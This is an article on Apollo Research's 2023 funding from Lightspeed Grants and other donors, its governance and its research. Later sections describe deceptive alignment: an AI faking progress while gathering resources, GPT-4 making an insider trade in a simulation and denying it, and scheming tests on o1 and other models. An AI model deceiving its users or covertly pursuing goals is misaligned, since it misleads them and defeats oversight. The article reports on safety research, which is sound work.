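# Lightspeed Grants' 2023 grant to Apollo Research

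## Apollo Research and Lightspeed Grants in mid-2023

In 2023 Lightspeed Grants recommended $277,169 for Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception. Lightspeed was a grant round funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Apollo was in its first year, which it had begun with a team of eight who could not say when they would be able to afford more people. It now tests models for leading AI companies before release. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, a profile of Apollo's chief executive, its tests appear in the system cards (safety documents published with new models) of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, among others.

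### What Apollo set out to do

Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues introduced Apollo Research on 30 May 2023 in *Announcing Apollo Research*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers publish. They called it an "evals" organization. Evals, or evaluations, test what an AI model can do or tends to do. According to Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024), their purpose is to learn more about the capabilities, tendencies and flaws of AI systems.

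Marius Hobbhahn was Apollo's director. Hobbhahn's online CV lists a doctorate in machine learning at Tübingen, with the thesis still being written, and a part-time research post until April 2023 at Epoch, which forecasts AI trends. Lee Sharkey led research and strategy, Dan Braun led engineering and Chris Akin ran operations. Lucius Bushnaq and Mikita Balesni were research scientists, and Jérémy Scheurer joined a few months later. The eighth founding member, Beren Millidge, left on good terms for another opportunity. Hobbhahn told Prospect, a British magazine, that the name came mainly from the Greek god of truth and light and had nothing to do with the Moon missions.

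Apollo chose to look for one failure, deception. Hobbhahn and colleagues defined it as a model seeming to pursue the goals its developers intended while in fact pursuing others and concealing this from human oversight. In its later work, Apollo uses "scheming" for an AI system's covert pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend.

Hobbhahn had made the case for this priority in September 2022, in *Why deceptive alignment matters for AGI safety*. Hobbhahn expected AI abilities to grow in small steps. An early system of roughly human ability could not overpower humanity, so if it showed a wrong goal, people would notice and correct it, but a system that hid the goal could gather resources and wait. Hobbhahn's example is an AI that is assigned to cure a disease but whose real goal is to collect paperclips. If it did so openly, someone would stop it at once, but a deceptive AI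 would fake progress on the cure and acquire resources in the cure's name. Hobbhahn also argued that companies will fix a product that misunderstands its instructions, because it annoys customers and threatens profits. A deceptive product may work fine for years, and the company may no longer exist by the time it does damage.

One reader called the essay's advice actively harmful, complaining that Hobbhahn shifted from a broad definition of deception, where a system passes every check and is still misaligned, to a narrow one, where the system actively works against its overseers. The reader wrote that most cases in which trial and error fails to catch a problem fit the broad definition, and that none of them requires the system to be adversarial. Hobbhahn conceded that the definition was inconsistent and softened the title, which had originally told safety researchers to focus "mostly" on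 deceptive alignment. The objection still applies to Apollo's plan because the 2023 definition is the narrow one, and a test for concealment will not catch a model that goes wrong unnoticed without hiding anything.

Hobbhahn also expected deception to be harder to make progress on than most alignment problems. This seems to conflict with the announcement, where detecting deception is "the most important and tractable step", but the two are compatible if the announcement's claim is about where to begin. Solving deception may be very hard, but a small team can start to measure it, and others can use the measurements. Hobbhahn and colleagues argued that good detection tools would give researchers better feedback on whether their alignment methods work, and AI companies evidence about a model before they deploy it.

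The team split the work in two. The behavioural arm would look at what models do. It would begin with the ingredients of deception, such as whether a model has goals, can reason about means to an end, and is aware of its own situation. The announcement compares this to pointing out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but cannot build one. In a reply underneath, Hobbhahn gave the order of work:

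1. Look for the ingredients while giving the model a lot of help, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).
2. Look for deception as a whole, with the same help.
3. Withdraw the help little by little and see whether the deception persists.
4. Work out which training methods make models more deceptive, and whether changes to the training make them less so.
5. Use the results to reduce the chance that companies deploy deceptive models.

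Hobbhahn was answering Lukas Finnveden, who had asked whether Apollo cared about a model's ability to deceive or its inclination to do so. Ability comes first because, as Finnveden pointed out, a model that never deceives may just be bad at it, so evidence about inclination is hard to interpret until someone has tested for ability.

Apollo's other line of work was interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal workings to explain how it produces its outputs. Apollo was developing a new unsupervised method and studying superposition, the tendency of networks to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that one neuron helps represent many concepts. Early experiments looked promising, but the team did not know whether the techniques would work on larger models and meant to "fail fast" if they did not. It also wanted to evaluate interpretability tools, for instance by testing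 whether they could find a backdoor in a network.

Hobbhahn and colleagues thought interpretability was too immature to use on the strongest models of 2023. But they expected that sufficiently capable models would eventually fool every behavioural test, and that auditors would then need some access to a model's internals ("white box" access). The long-term plan was to combine interpretability and behavioural testing into one set of tests.

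Apollo planned to use those tests as an external auditor of the companies building the most capable models, and to advise lawmakers who were drafting rules on audits. The audits depended on access that Apollo could request but not compel. The team promised that if the tools proved inadequate, it would publicize this and argue against releasing potentially dangerous models. It did not expect audits alone to make AI safe. At best, they would let developers try again after a failed attempt at alignment, when they might otherwise get only one attempt. A commenter asked what should happen after a model tests positive for a dangerous capability. Sharkey agreed that people had neglected the question and pointed to forthcoming work by others.

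Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that research of this kind could itself produce a dangerous model, or a blueprint for one. They argued that current models were too weak to cause the harms they had in mind, so the information was worth the risk for now, and said they would reassess regularly. They also argued that the field needed them even though another evaluation team, ARC Evals, was already testing models for a wide range of abilities, including self-replication and acquiring resources. They described their own approach as narrower and deeper than ARC's, and wrote that a second, partly independent team would be worth having even without that difference.

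### Apollo's finances at launch

Apollo had enough "starter funding" to begin work, but was $1.4M short for its first year. Apollo Research (2023) estimated, in the version on its website dated 29 May, that the team could effectively use another $4–6M. The team raised this estimate to $7–10M on LessWrong on 4 June, after changing its hiring plans. The $1.4M better reflects what Apollo needed in 2023, since the larger sums were an upper limit on what donors could usefully add. Salaries were below competitive rates, and hiring would wait until the gap closed. The team said it was constrained more by a shortage of engineers and hands-on researchers than by a lack of ideas.

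Apollo could already take charitable donations through its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, a research organization with tax-exempt status in the United States. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. According to Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, the sponsor can take on payroll, accounts, legal compliance and visas for a fee, while the founders keep control of decisions. Akin is among the clients who recommend the service there, saying it let Apollo launch "far more quickly than we could have on our own". Apollo planned to leave the sponsor after six to twelve months, and had not decided whether to become a non-profit or some limited kind of company.

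### A faster grant round

On 7 June 2023, eight days after Apollo's announcement on LessWrong, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) invited applications for a new grant round. Oliver Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. The round had a planned budget of $5M, with Tallinn as the primary funder, and applicants could request anything from $5,000 to $5M. The list of aims put reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI first, ahead of work on engineered pathogens and on the reasoning of important decision-makers.

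The application form was supposed to take an hour or two to fill in. Applicants would normally hear back in 30 to 60 days, but those with an urgent need could tick a box for "venture grants" and get an answer within 14 days.

Habryka had spent more than five years making grants, at the Long-Term Future Fund and at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organizes grant recommendations for Tallinn and other funders. He wrote that the forms were needlessly complicated and that replies could take months, often without updates. Donors made the delay worse by playing what he called "donor-chicken", in which each waits to see whether another will fund an organization first, leaving the applicant unable to plan. He also thought donors had poor options. They could look for projects among their acquaintances, set up a foundation, or give their money to a fund and not see how it was used. Lightspeed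 would let them read the applications and choose which evaluators to trust.

Other evidence from that year supports the complaint about slowness. In September Hobbhahn published *There should be more AI safety orgs*, arguing that the field was underfunded and was turning away good people. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, replied that it wanted to spend more on AI safety but that she was the only person there working primarily on grants for technical research. She added that it set a higher bar for seeding a new organization than for, for example, supporting the same person through a career change. So a shortage of people to assess grants could delay a group like Apollo even when money was available.

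Habryka told a commenter that Lightspeed was modelled as a kind of spinoff of SFF, and was also meant to create some competition among the ways Tallinn and other funders could distribute money. None of Lightspeed's evaluators had served in the previous SFF round or would serve in the next, so an organization that applied to both would get two independent evaluations. For its 14-day option, Lightspeed drew on SFF's Speculation Grants, quick grants that designated people can make before a full round ends. Those people could now spend their SFF balances on Lightspeed applicants.

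### How the S-Process divides the money

Lightspeed also adopted SFF's S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), which turns several people's judgements into grant amounts. Lightcone had written the software, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*. About five evaluators took part in the Lightspeed round. For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The funders decide how much money each evaluator can distribute.

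The program first calculates what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part. Evaluators often like the same applicants, so their funding overlaps, and the program refunds the duplicate money. In Habryka's example, four evaluators each give $1,000 to an organization that should get $1,000 in total, so each pays $250 and gets $750 back. Each evaluator then spends the refund on the next choice on their own list, ignoring what the others are doing. This can create new overlaps, so the program repeats the cycle until the refunds are zero or very small.

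When *k* evaluators back the same dollar, each pays 1/*k* of it. This split applies to each dollar separately, so evaluators need not agree on an amount. Suppose one evaluator would give an organization $1,000 and another would give $600. They split the first $600 equally and the more generous one pays the remaining $400, so they pay $700 and $300 in total. The organization receives the $1,000 its strongest supporter chose, rather than the $800 average.

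The system deliberately favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited to fund. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which describes the calculation slightly differently, with evaluators taking turns to allocate money, warns that the results therefore do not represent the group's average opinion. Apollo did not need the support of a majority to be recommended, and one enthusiastic evaluator with enough budget could have been enough. After seeing the evaluations, the funders could change how much they gave or withdraw entirely.

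In a later forum thread, *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, a participant pointed out that the S-Process is an odd choice for a fast fund because it cannot run until every input is in place, so something small can delay the whole round. Habryka answered that the speed came from the venture grants, which individuals could approve on their own, and that the main round had met its deadline or missed it by a week or two. The process was labour-intensive, though. Five evaluators received $20,000 each, and Lightcone's staff put in roughly eight months of work to distribute about $10M, twice the budget announced in June.

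SFF held a round in the second half of 2023, at the same time as Lightspeed's. The applicant pools were similar, and Tallinn was again the largest funder. To avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both, the organizers set Lightspeed's amounts first and then used them in SFF's calculation.

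## The Lightspeed grant: amount, timing and purpose

The public record of the grant is one row in the table where the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) announced the results of its own round from the second half of 2023. SFF included Lightspeed's recommendations in the table at Tallinn's request. The row lists a Lightspeed total of $277,169 for Apollo. Lightspeed made its recommendations in two tranches. Apollo's first tranche was $239,500, which leaves $37,669 for the second.

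Lightspeed's organizers did not publish their own table. They thought they should have, but it seemed less urgent once SFF had included the figures. SFF had evidently expected them to publish one, because it still lists the purpose and receiving charity for dozens of the smaller recipients as "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement".

Apollo's row gives the purpose as "General Support", which means that Apollo could spend the money on any of its work. That summer, Apollo was budgeting about $200,000 a year for each technical employee, including computing and office costs, so the grant would have paid for one such employee for a little over sixteen months.

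SFF's 2023 table lists the receiving charity as "N/A", even though Apollo had a fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, which SFF names beside a grant from the following year. Only two other recipients in the table have "N/A" in that column, Amodo Design, which is a limited company, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Perhaps Tallinn's money was to go directly to Apollo rather than through a charity, but SFF does not explain the entry.

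### Three totals for the same donor

Sources report Tallinn's 2023 support for Apollo as $277,169, $643,000 or $882,500. All three figures are correct, but they include different payments.

Apollo's row also lists $490,000 from Tallinn through SFF and $115,331 through SFC (Survival and Flourishing .Com, which is linked to SFF). The Future of Life Institute, the other funder in SFF's round, gave Apollo nothing. Tallinn's three amounts total $882,500, so a little under a third of his funding for Apollo that year came through Lightspeed.

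The row lists $490,000 twice, once as SFF's recommendation and once in brackets as a Speculation Grant, but the row's total is $490,000, not $980,000. According to SFF's footnote, SFF deducts the Speculation Grant from its final recommendation and pays the difference. If the Speculation Grant is larger, the recipient keeps it and gets nothing more. Apollo's two figures are equal, so SFF's full round added nothing to what Apollo had already received.

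The figure of $643,000 comes from the running list in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund collects its recommendations from every round. It is the $882,500 without Lightspeed's first tranche:

| Tallinn's 2023 money for Apollo | Amount | Part of the $643,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed, first tranche | $239,500 | No |
| Lightspeed, second tranche | $37,669 | Yes |
| SFF (the Speculation Grant) | $490,000 | Yes |
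| SFC | $115,331 | Yes |
| Total | $882,500 | $643,000 |

The running list omits most of Lightspeed's support for Apollo and has no note about this, but other recipients show the same pattern. The 2023 table gives the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience a Lightspeed total of $339,900. The running list includes only $23,000 of that, leaving out the $316,900 from the first tranche. Similarly, Amodo Design has $41,000 in the table but only $6,000 in the running list.

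The second tranche also seems to be tied to the SFC money. Neither amount is round, but together they come to exactly $153,000. The only other recipient with money in SFC's column is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and its second tranche and SFC amount also add up to a round sum, $420,000. This suggests that someone chose a total and then split it between two channels. If so, the $37,669 reflects how the total was split and doesn't show that Lightspeed's evaluators thought Apollo deserved exactly that much more.

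All of these figures are recommendations or amounts the funders intended to pay, not records of payment. For some recipients, the gap between recommendation and payment was large. Orthogonal, an AI alignment research group, has the biggest Lightspeed total in the table, $493,000, but a mark in its row shows that a $275,000 Speculation Grant replaced the second tranche. It was therefore due $438,000 from Lightspeed and $275,000 from the Speculation Grant. Across SFF and Lightspeed together, the recommendations came to $18.78M and the expected payments to $21.29M. The difference came from Speculation Grants that were larger than the final recommendation and from a grant that Tallinn made to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative. Apollo's row has no such mark and its Speculation Grant was no larger than the recommendation, so the whole $277,169 was due to be paid, though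 the table does not confirm that it was.

### When the money came

Apollo Research already had its starter funding when the Lightspeed round opened, and applications closed on 6 July. The grant was therefore early support rather than founding money. It equaled about a fifth of the $1.4M that Apollo was short for its first year.

The Lightspeed grant was probably not Tallinn's first money for Apollo. That summer Apollo applied for funds on Manifund, a website where projects post funding requests and donors discuss them in public. The application mentions posts that Apollo would publish "in late July or early August", so it dates from July or slightly earlier. Austin Chen of Manifund commented that he expected Lightspeed or SFF to fund Apollo as well. Apollo replied that it had about $500,000 from SFF Speculation Grants and that SFF's round had not closed. That sum must be the $490,000 in the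 table. Apollo had it by about July, though it is unclear how much earlier.

Both Apollo and SFF list the $490,000 under SFF, so there is no good reason to count it as a Lightspeed grant. A quick grant to a Lightspeed applicant could have looked much like this one, however, because Lightspeed's 14-day option relied on SFF's Speculation Grants.

Lightspeed's main decisions came in August. On 29 July its organizers wrote to the more than 200 applicants who had asked for a quick answer while staying in the main round. They said that the time for quick grants was over, that final decisions would probably arrive on 14 August, and that money would go out by the end of August. At least one applicant's decision email went out on 8 August. If Apollo's first tranche of $239,500 followed this timetable, it arrived around the end of August or soon after. That would have suited Apollo, which hoped to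 bring in more researchers by the end of September or early in the fourth quarter.

The second tranche is harder to date. In the forum thread *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, Habryka recalled that more money came in after the decisions, which led Lightspeed to reverse some rejections. The amounts fit this account. First tranches total about $5.67M, close to the $5M Lightspeed had announced, and second tranches total about $3.95M. Of the 95 recipients, 27 received nothing in the first tranche, as one would expect if Lightspeed had initially rejected many of them. Lightspeed had already chosen to fund Apollo from the original pot, so the later money was a top-up.

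The second tranche came after the August decisions. SFF considered Lightspeed's amounts when setting its own, and its running list includes the second tranche in its round from the second half of 2023. The best guess for the date is late 2023, but neither organization gives a day or month.

### What Apollo disclosed

Apollo does not seem to have publicly named Lightspeed as a funder. It wrote in its Manifund application that it could not disclose a detailed list of funders and had "multiple institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety space". When Chen pressed for at least a total, Apollo checked with its biggest funders and then gave two amounts, SFF's and a larger one from Open Philanthropy. It put the combined total from all other funders at under $200,000. Lightspeed's absence from that answer means little, since its main round had probably not been decided yet.

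Apollo Research's later statements are no more specific. In its one-year update of May 2024, it counted seven sources of philanthropic funding to date but did not name them in that passage. Its current company profile, *About Apollo*, gives a year-by-year history and mentions no funders. The evidence that Lightspeed backed Apollo therefore comes from the funders. It is good evidence for the amount, since SFF was reporting grants from its own main donor, but it does not show how Apollo used the money.

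### Apollo's place in the round

Lightspeed received about 600 applications. Applicants could name a default amount and a maximum. The defaults totaled about $150M and the maximums about $350M. The original $5M budget would have covered roughly 3% of the default total, and the final $9.62M covered about 6%. About one in six applicants received a grant, which is higher than the share of money funded because many of the grants were small.

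Habryka assessed applications himself and found $15–20M worth that met the standard he had applied in earlier rounds at SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund. He guessed that he could have found another $5–10M with more time. By his judgement, Lightspeed turned down a good deal of work that he would have funded in other years.

Apollo's $277,169 was about 3% of the money and the tenth-largest Lightspeed total in the table. The median recipient got $54,900. In the first tranche, before the extra money came in, Apollo ranked fifth, behind Orthogonal, FAR AI, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, and the Campaign for Responsible AI. Apollo ranked high partly because it had a team of eight, which could use more money than the many individuals asking for a salary or a small project budget. FAR AI, another AI safety research organization, had a Lightspeed total of $472,577.

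A high rank also does not show that the evaluators agreed about Apollo, since the S-Process gives the most weight to an applicant's strongest supporters. The evaluators' reasoning would show whether they agreed, but none of it appears to be public. Lightspeed had warned applicants that its staff, evaluators or funders might publish evaluations, and SFF lets its evaluators share what they entered if they protect the privacy of applicants and of colleagues who want to stay anonymous. SFF also puts an asterisk beside any grant that an evaluator wants to disown publicly, and the lack of any in 2023 is the closest thing to a published opinion.

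Lightspeed did not become a regular source of money for Apollo or anyone else. When a forum user asked why there had been no second round, Habryka answered that one of the main obstacles was funding. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and FTX, the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange, was suing Lightcone. Habryka was interested in starting again but thought it would cost about $500,000 a year just to run the rounds.

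## Apollo's other early backers and its later funding

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave Apollo more in 2023 than all its other known donors combined. The foundation's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) lists a grant of $1,535,480 for startup costs, awarded in June 2023. The foundation expected Apollo to research ways of testing AI models for alignment and safety, chiefly through interpretability and work on detecting deception. It also mentioned Apollo's plans for AI governance research.

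The grant was slightly larger than Apollo's $1.4M shortfall at the end of May. It probably covered that shortfall on its own, unless Apollo already expected the money in May and was counting it as starter funding. By about July, Apollo could pay its existing team for roughly a year but could not afford to hire everyone it wanted.

### Donors on Manifund

Apollo asked for about $600,000 in *Hire 3 additional AI safety research engineers / scientists* on Manifund, to add one person for evaluations, one for interpretability and one to work across both. Most of what it raised came from "regrantors", people who choose how to distribute a budget from Manifund. Tristan Hume gave $200,000 and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave $100,000, after the two agreed on a joint sum. Marcus Abramovitch also contributed. Manifund reported that summer that the grant was the largest on the platform to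 date.

Manifund's transaction list shows that Apollo first withdrew $310,249, and later $15,160, $4,000 and $10,000. The total is $339,409, a little over half of what Apollo had asked for. The last two withdrawals came after 2023.

Hubinger thought Apollo's agenda was close to ideal for a new alignment organization because it combined tests for deception with interpretability. He had mentored Hobbhahn in SERI MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, and declared this as a conflict of interest. Hume pointed to earlier interpretability work by Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, which had contributed to research at the AI company Anthropic. Hume also thought that outsiders could do evaluations well without much computing power, and that a London office could hire people who would struggle to get a US visa.

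The donors' most common doubt, raised by Hubinger and another commenter, Anton Makiievskyi, was that Apollo would grow too fast. Apollo answered that growing too slowly was its bigger risk. Several of its staff had managed people before, and it could skip a hiring round if it had grown too quickly, whereas filling a post took about three months. It expected to have 15–30 people by June 2024 if it got the funding.

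Hubinger also feared that a small organization would struggle to access the most advanced models. That would be a particular waste if Apollo's staff could otherwise have done safety work inside the large AI companies, where access is easier. The worry was reasonable in 2023, when Apollo had no agreements to point to, but it proved too pessimistic. Apollo says it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025.

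Abramovitch found Apollo expensive per person. Apollo replied that its $200,000 per employee covered overheads, such as pensions and visas, that independent researchers usually leave out of their applications. Its salaries were two to ten times lower than those at the large AI companies.

Abramovitch also did not understand why SFF and Open Philanthropy had not funded Apollo in full. One guess was that they feared seeding another organization that would end up accelerating AI. Apollo said that it trained no models, so becoming such an organization would take a lot of effort. Austin Chen of Manifund, deliberately arguing the other side, suggested that regrantors might do more good as the first donors to small projects, since Apollo was popular and would find money elsewhere. Apollo replied that its popularity had worked against it. Several funders had either assumed that someone else had already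 covered the whole funding gap or offered less because they expected others to give more. Habryka had complained about this "donor-chicken" when launching Lightspeed.

Chen's point has held up fairly well. In a 2026 review of its early grants, Manifund included Apollo among its successes but called the grant less exciting than some others, because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given Apollo about $2M.

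### Shares of the early money

The known grants from Apollo's first year come to about $2.76M:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 | 56% |
| Jaan Tallinn, all channels | $882,500 | 32% |
| Donors on Manifund | $339,409 | 12% |
| Total | $2,757,389 | 100% |

Tallinn's money includes Lightspeed's $277,169, which is about 10% of the total. Without the $14,000 that arrived through Manifund after 2023, the total is $2.74M and the rounded shares stay the same.

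The total is a minimum because it leaves out Apollo's unnamed private donors. Even if the table omits the full $200,000 that Apollo stated as the upper limit for its smaller funders in the summer of 2023, Lightspeed's share falls only to about 9%, but unnamed donors may have given more later that year.

Apollo started with less money than some comparable groups. It told Chen that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had started with $10M and received another $10M a year later. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7M in its first year, about twice what its known donors gave.

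The table also leaves out support that Hobbhahn received before Apollo existed. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists $30,103 for Hobbhahn's research on AI safety, which the fund approved in February 2022. According to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team made the grant while working for the Long-Term Future Fund, it was a nine-month stipend for independent research alongside Hobbhahn's doctorate. The team now lists Apollo's founding among the grant's outcomes. Apollo was founded after the grant, but the stipend paid for Hobbhahn's own research, not for setting up an organization.

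In May 2022 the fund also approved grants to two of Apollo's future founders. Hobbhahn was to receive $50,000 to pilot a program that would nudge promising people into AI safety sooner, and Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues were to receive $125,000 to study why neural networks develop separate modules. Habryka, Lightspeed's organizer, was one of the fund's managers at the time, so he belonged to a small group of grantmakers that had already backed members of Apollo's team.

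### Grants after 2023

Open Philanthropy remained the largest known donor. In May 2024 it recommended another $2,178,700, this time for general support, bringing its total to about $3.71M. It now described Apollo as focusing on capability evaluations, interpretability research and governance.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $251,000 from Tallinn in 2024, paid through Rethink Priorities. This was less than a third of what he had given the year before. Apollo was still looking for donors that December, when it wrote in its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024) that it had room for more funding.

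Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists no grant to Apollo. SFF recommended $34.33M in that round, after an initial estimate of $10–20M, so a shortage of money does not explain the absence. SFF does not list unsuccessful applicants, so Apollo may have been turned down or never applied.

In December 2025 Apollo was announced as one of 11 new grantees of the AI Safety Fund, which chose them from more than 100 proposals. Apollo's project was to build "black box" monitors, which are meant to detect scheming from an AI agent's observable behaviour without using the model's internals. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* gives a total of over $5M for the 11 grants but no individual amounts. An equal split would give each grantee about $455,000, though the actual amounts could differ widely.

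In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Apollo received $9,000 from Tallinn and $306,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune is the main source of Open Philanthropy's money. The recipient was now a company, Apollo Research PBC, and the purpose was narrower than in earlier years: "General support of AI scheming and governance work". The fund used similar wording for other companies in that round, such as TamperSec and Ulyssean, while most charities received plain general support. The wording is probably meant to keep charitable money away from a company's commercial work.

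The grants after 2023 with known amounts total about $2.76M, almost exactly as much as the early money. That is far too little to have funded Apollo's growth to around forty people by 2026, since a staff of that size would cost roughly $8M a year at the 2023 rate of $200,000 per technical employee. Apollo must have found most of the money elsewhere, presumably from paid evaluations, donors it has not named and, most recently, investors.

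### The change to a public benefit corporation

In May 2023, with Apollo's legal form still undecided, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought the organization might sell audits, interpretability tools or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). But they warned that trying to maximize profit from these services would create "obvious perverse incentives", and they were unsure whether a for-profit organization could be fully compatible with reducing catastrophic risks. They would have preferred to rely entirely on philanthropic or public money. They would decide whether to sell services based on how much philanthropic money was available and whether they could find a product that both made money and increased safety.

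They promised that, in taking that route, Apollo would have no legal obligation to maximize profit and would choose donors and investors who shared its safety goals.

Apollo's plan was firmer by the time it applied to Manifund that summer. It now intended to become, within a year, a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It expected this to help it grow faster and draw on more kinds of funding. Donors on Manifund could therefore see that Apollo planned to become a for-profit company, and Abramovitch backed it despite preferring that it stay a non-profit and not sell audits.

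Apollo's change from a non-profit to a company took about two and a half years. Apollo Research (2026) announced it on 20 January 2026, arguing that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a non-profit would struggle to meet it. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what the most advanced AI systems require, and that catching up would take a much larger organization. Over the longer term, it expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it. This argument is more commercial than the one from 2023, when becoming a company was partly a fallback in case philanthropy fell short. In 2026, Apollo presented it as the better way to pursue its mission.

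The new company set up a product team, which began with tools for monitoring AI agents. To pay for it, Apollo raised a seed round led by the investment firm 50Y. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it accepted, but did not give an amount. Manifund estimates the round at about $20M. If that is right, the round raised about seven times as much as all of Apollo's known donors gave in its first year. Philanthropy would continue to pay for part of the governance work and some of the research.

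An outside firm valued the intellectual property that Apollo wanted to transfer from the non-profit to the company, and the company bought it at that price. Early donors' grants had helped to pay for the work, so without the purchase, investors would have received the results of charitable spending for free. Apollo Research had not settled the non-profit's future in January, but said that the remaining funds would go toward its original mission. Possible uses included building up the field of evaluations and research on scheming.

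### Safeguards against bad incentives

Apollo's choice of a PBC fits its promise to avoid a legal duty to maximize profit. Apollo also said that its investors understood and supported its mission. Its main new safeguard is to reserve the third board seat, and the sixth if the board grows that large, for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a special mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors would be a minority of the board, and the announcement does not mention a veto, so the other directors could outvote them unless they have powers that Apollo has not described. Apollo said it was still working on further governance mechanisms.

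The 2023 warning was mainly about selling audits. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) had addressed this two months before the change. Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluators should be properly paid, at least until the field finds a better arrangement. It refuses work if payment depends on the result or if it would have to misrepresent its findings. Staff with a financial interest in a company may not help evaluate it. Apollo also does not accept separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

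These rules prevent a client from paying extra for a favourable result, but a company that dislikes one evaluation can still decline to buy the next, so an evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to keep its clients happy. The product arm could add to this pressure, because it gives priority to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, and some of those may also be evaluation clients. The published norms seem to allow Apollo to sell them monitoring software, since such a sale would be neither a grant nor an investment. But Apollo has published only part of its policy, and the rest may cover these sales.

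The AI Safety Fund grant is harder to judge under the rule on outside grants. The fund's backers include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Tallinn and several foundations, and Apollo evaluates models for some of those companies. An independent institute originally ran the fund. The Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded, took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Some of the grant money came indirectly from companies whose direct grants Apollo says it would refuse, although no single company gave Apollo the grant and the foundations' money dilutes the companies' influence.

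## What Apollo Research went on to produce

### The 2023 trading demonstration

Apollo's first widely noticed result was a demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act as a trader at a fictional firm. According to Inquirer Technology's *AI bots can lie and perform insider trading*, the model received a tip about an upcoming merger, and staff told it that trading on the tip was illegal. It agreed that it should comply. After someone suggested that the firm was struggling financially, GPT-4 made the trade, reasoning that the risk of not acting outweighed the risk of insider trading. When staff asked, it denied having used inside information.

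Nobody had prompted the model to deceive, according to *GPT-4 Wouldn't Lie to Me . . . Would It?*, a summary published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Apollo Research found that the behaviour occurred consistently and that the model persisted in it when questioned directly. The experiment was a simulation and involved no real trades. It showed that a model could deceive its users without being instructed to, but one model in one invented situation is weak evidence of how often this happens in real work.

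The demonstration was a small experiment, but it reached policymakers in the UK and the US. Members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented it at the summit, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Yoshua Bengio referred to it in a statement for a US Senate forum, and Gary Gensler, then head of the US securities regulator, mentioned it in a speech on AI and law. The UK's AI Safety Institute also contracted Apollo to develop tests for deception, according to Apollo Research's one-year update (2024).

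### Interpretability

Interpretability, the other half of the 2023 plan, went less well. The team's main project was the Local Interaction Basis, a method for redescribing a network's activity in terms of features that matter to its computation and interact with few other features. The results were mostly negative. The team had meant to "fail fast", but it built a new theory and a new method together in about nine months, which made it hard to check each separately, and it moved to large models before it was sure about toy ones. It also kept its work private for the first six months because it feared that publication would speed up progress in AI capabilities. Apollo Research later wrote that the lack of outside feedback had hurt the work more than expected. The team did publish an improved way of training sparse dictionaries, which describe a network's activity as combinations of a few features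 from a long list, and later a method for splitting a network's parameters into understandable parts. When Apollo Research (2026) described its work that May, it covered scheming research, monitoring and governance, and did not mention interpretability.

### Scheming tests before release

Apollo's behavioural work began, as planned, with the abilities that deception requires. In August 2024 Apollo published results for OpenAI's GPT-4o on 14 tasks that covered self-awareness, reasoning about others' beliefs and scheming. The model did well at answering questions about what others believe but poorly when it had to use such reasoning while acting as an agent, so Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. A later note in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that these "precursor" tests had limited power to predict how models did on tests of scheming itself.

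Apollo published its first large set of those tests on 5 December 2024, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*. Apollo tested six models and found that several could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. "In-context" means that the model gets the goal, and learns that it conflicts with its developers' wishes, during the task rather than in training.

One of the models was o1, which Apollo had tested for OpenAI before release. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes the same basic design for each test. The developer's instructions told the model to pursue a certain goal strongly, and the model then worked on a task alone at a computer's command line. While working, it found unambiguous evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could then switch to the intended goal or keep pursuing the original one, either openly or covertly. Only covert pursuit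 counted as scheming, and the scenarios made scheming the best way to achieve the original goal.

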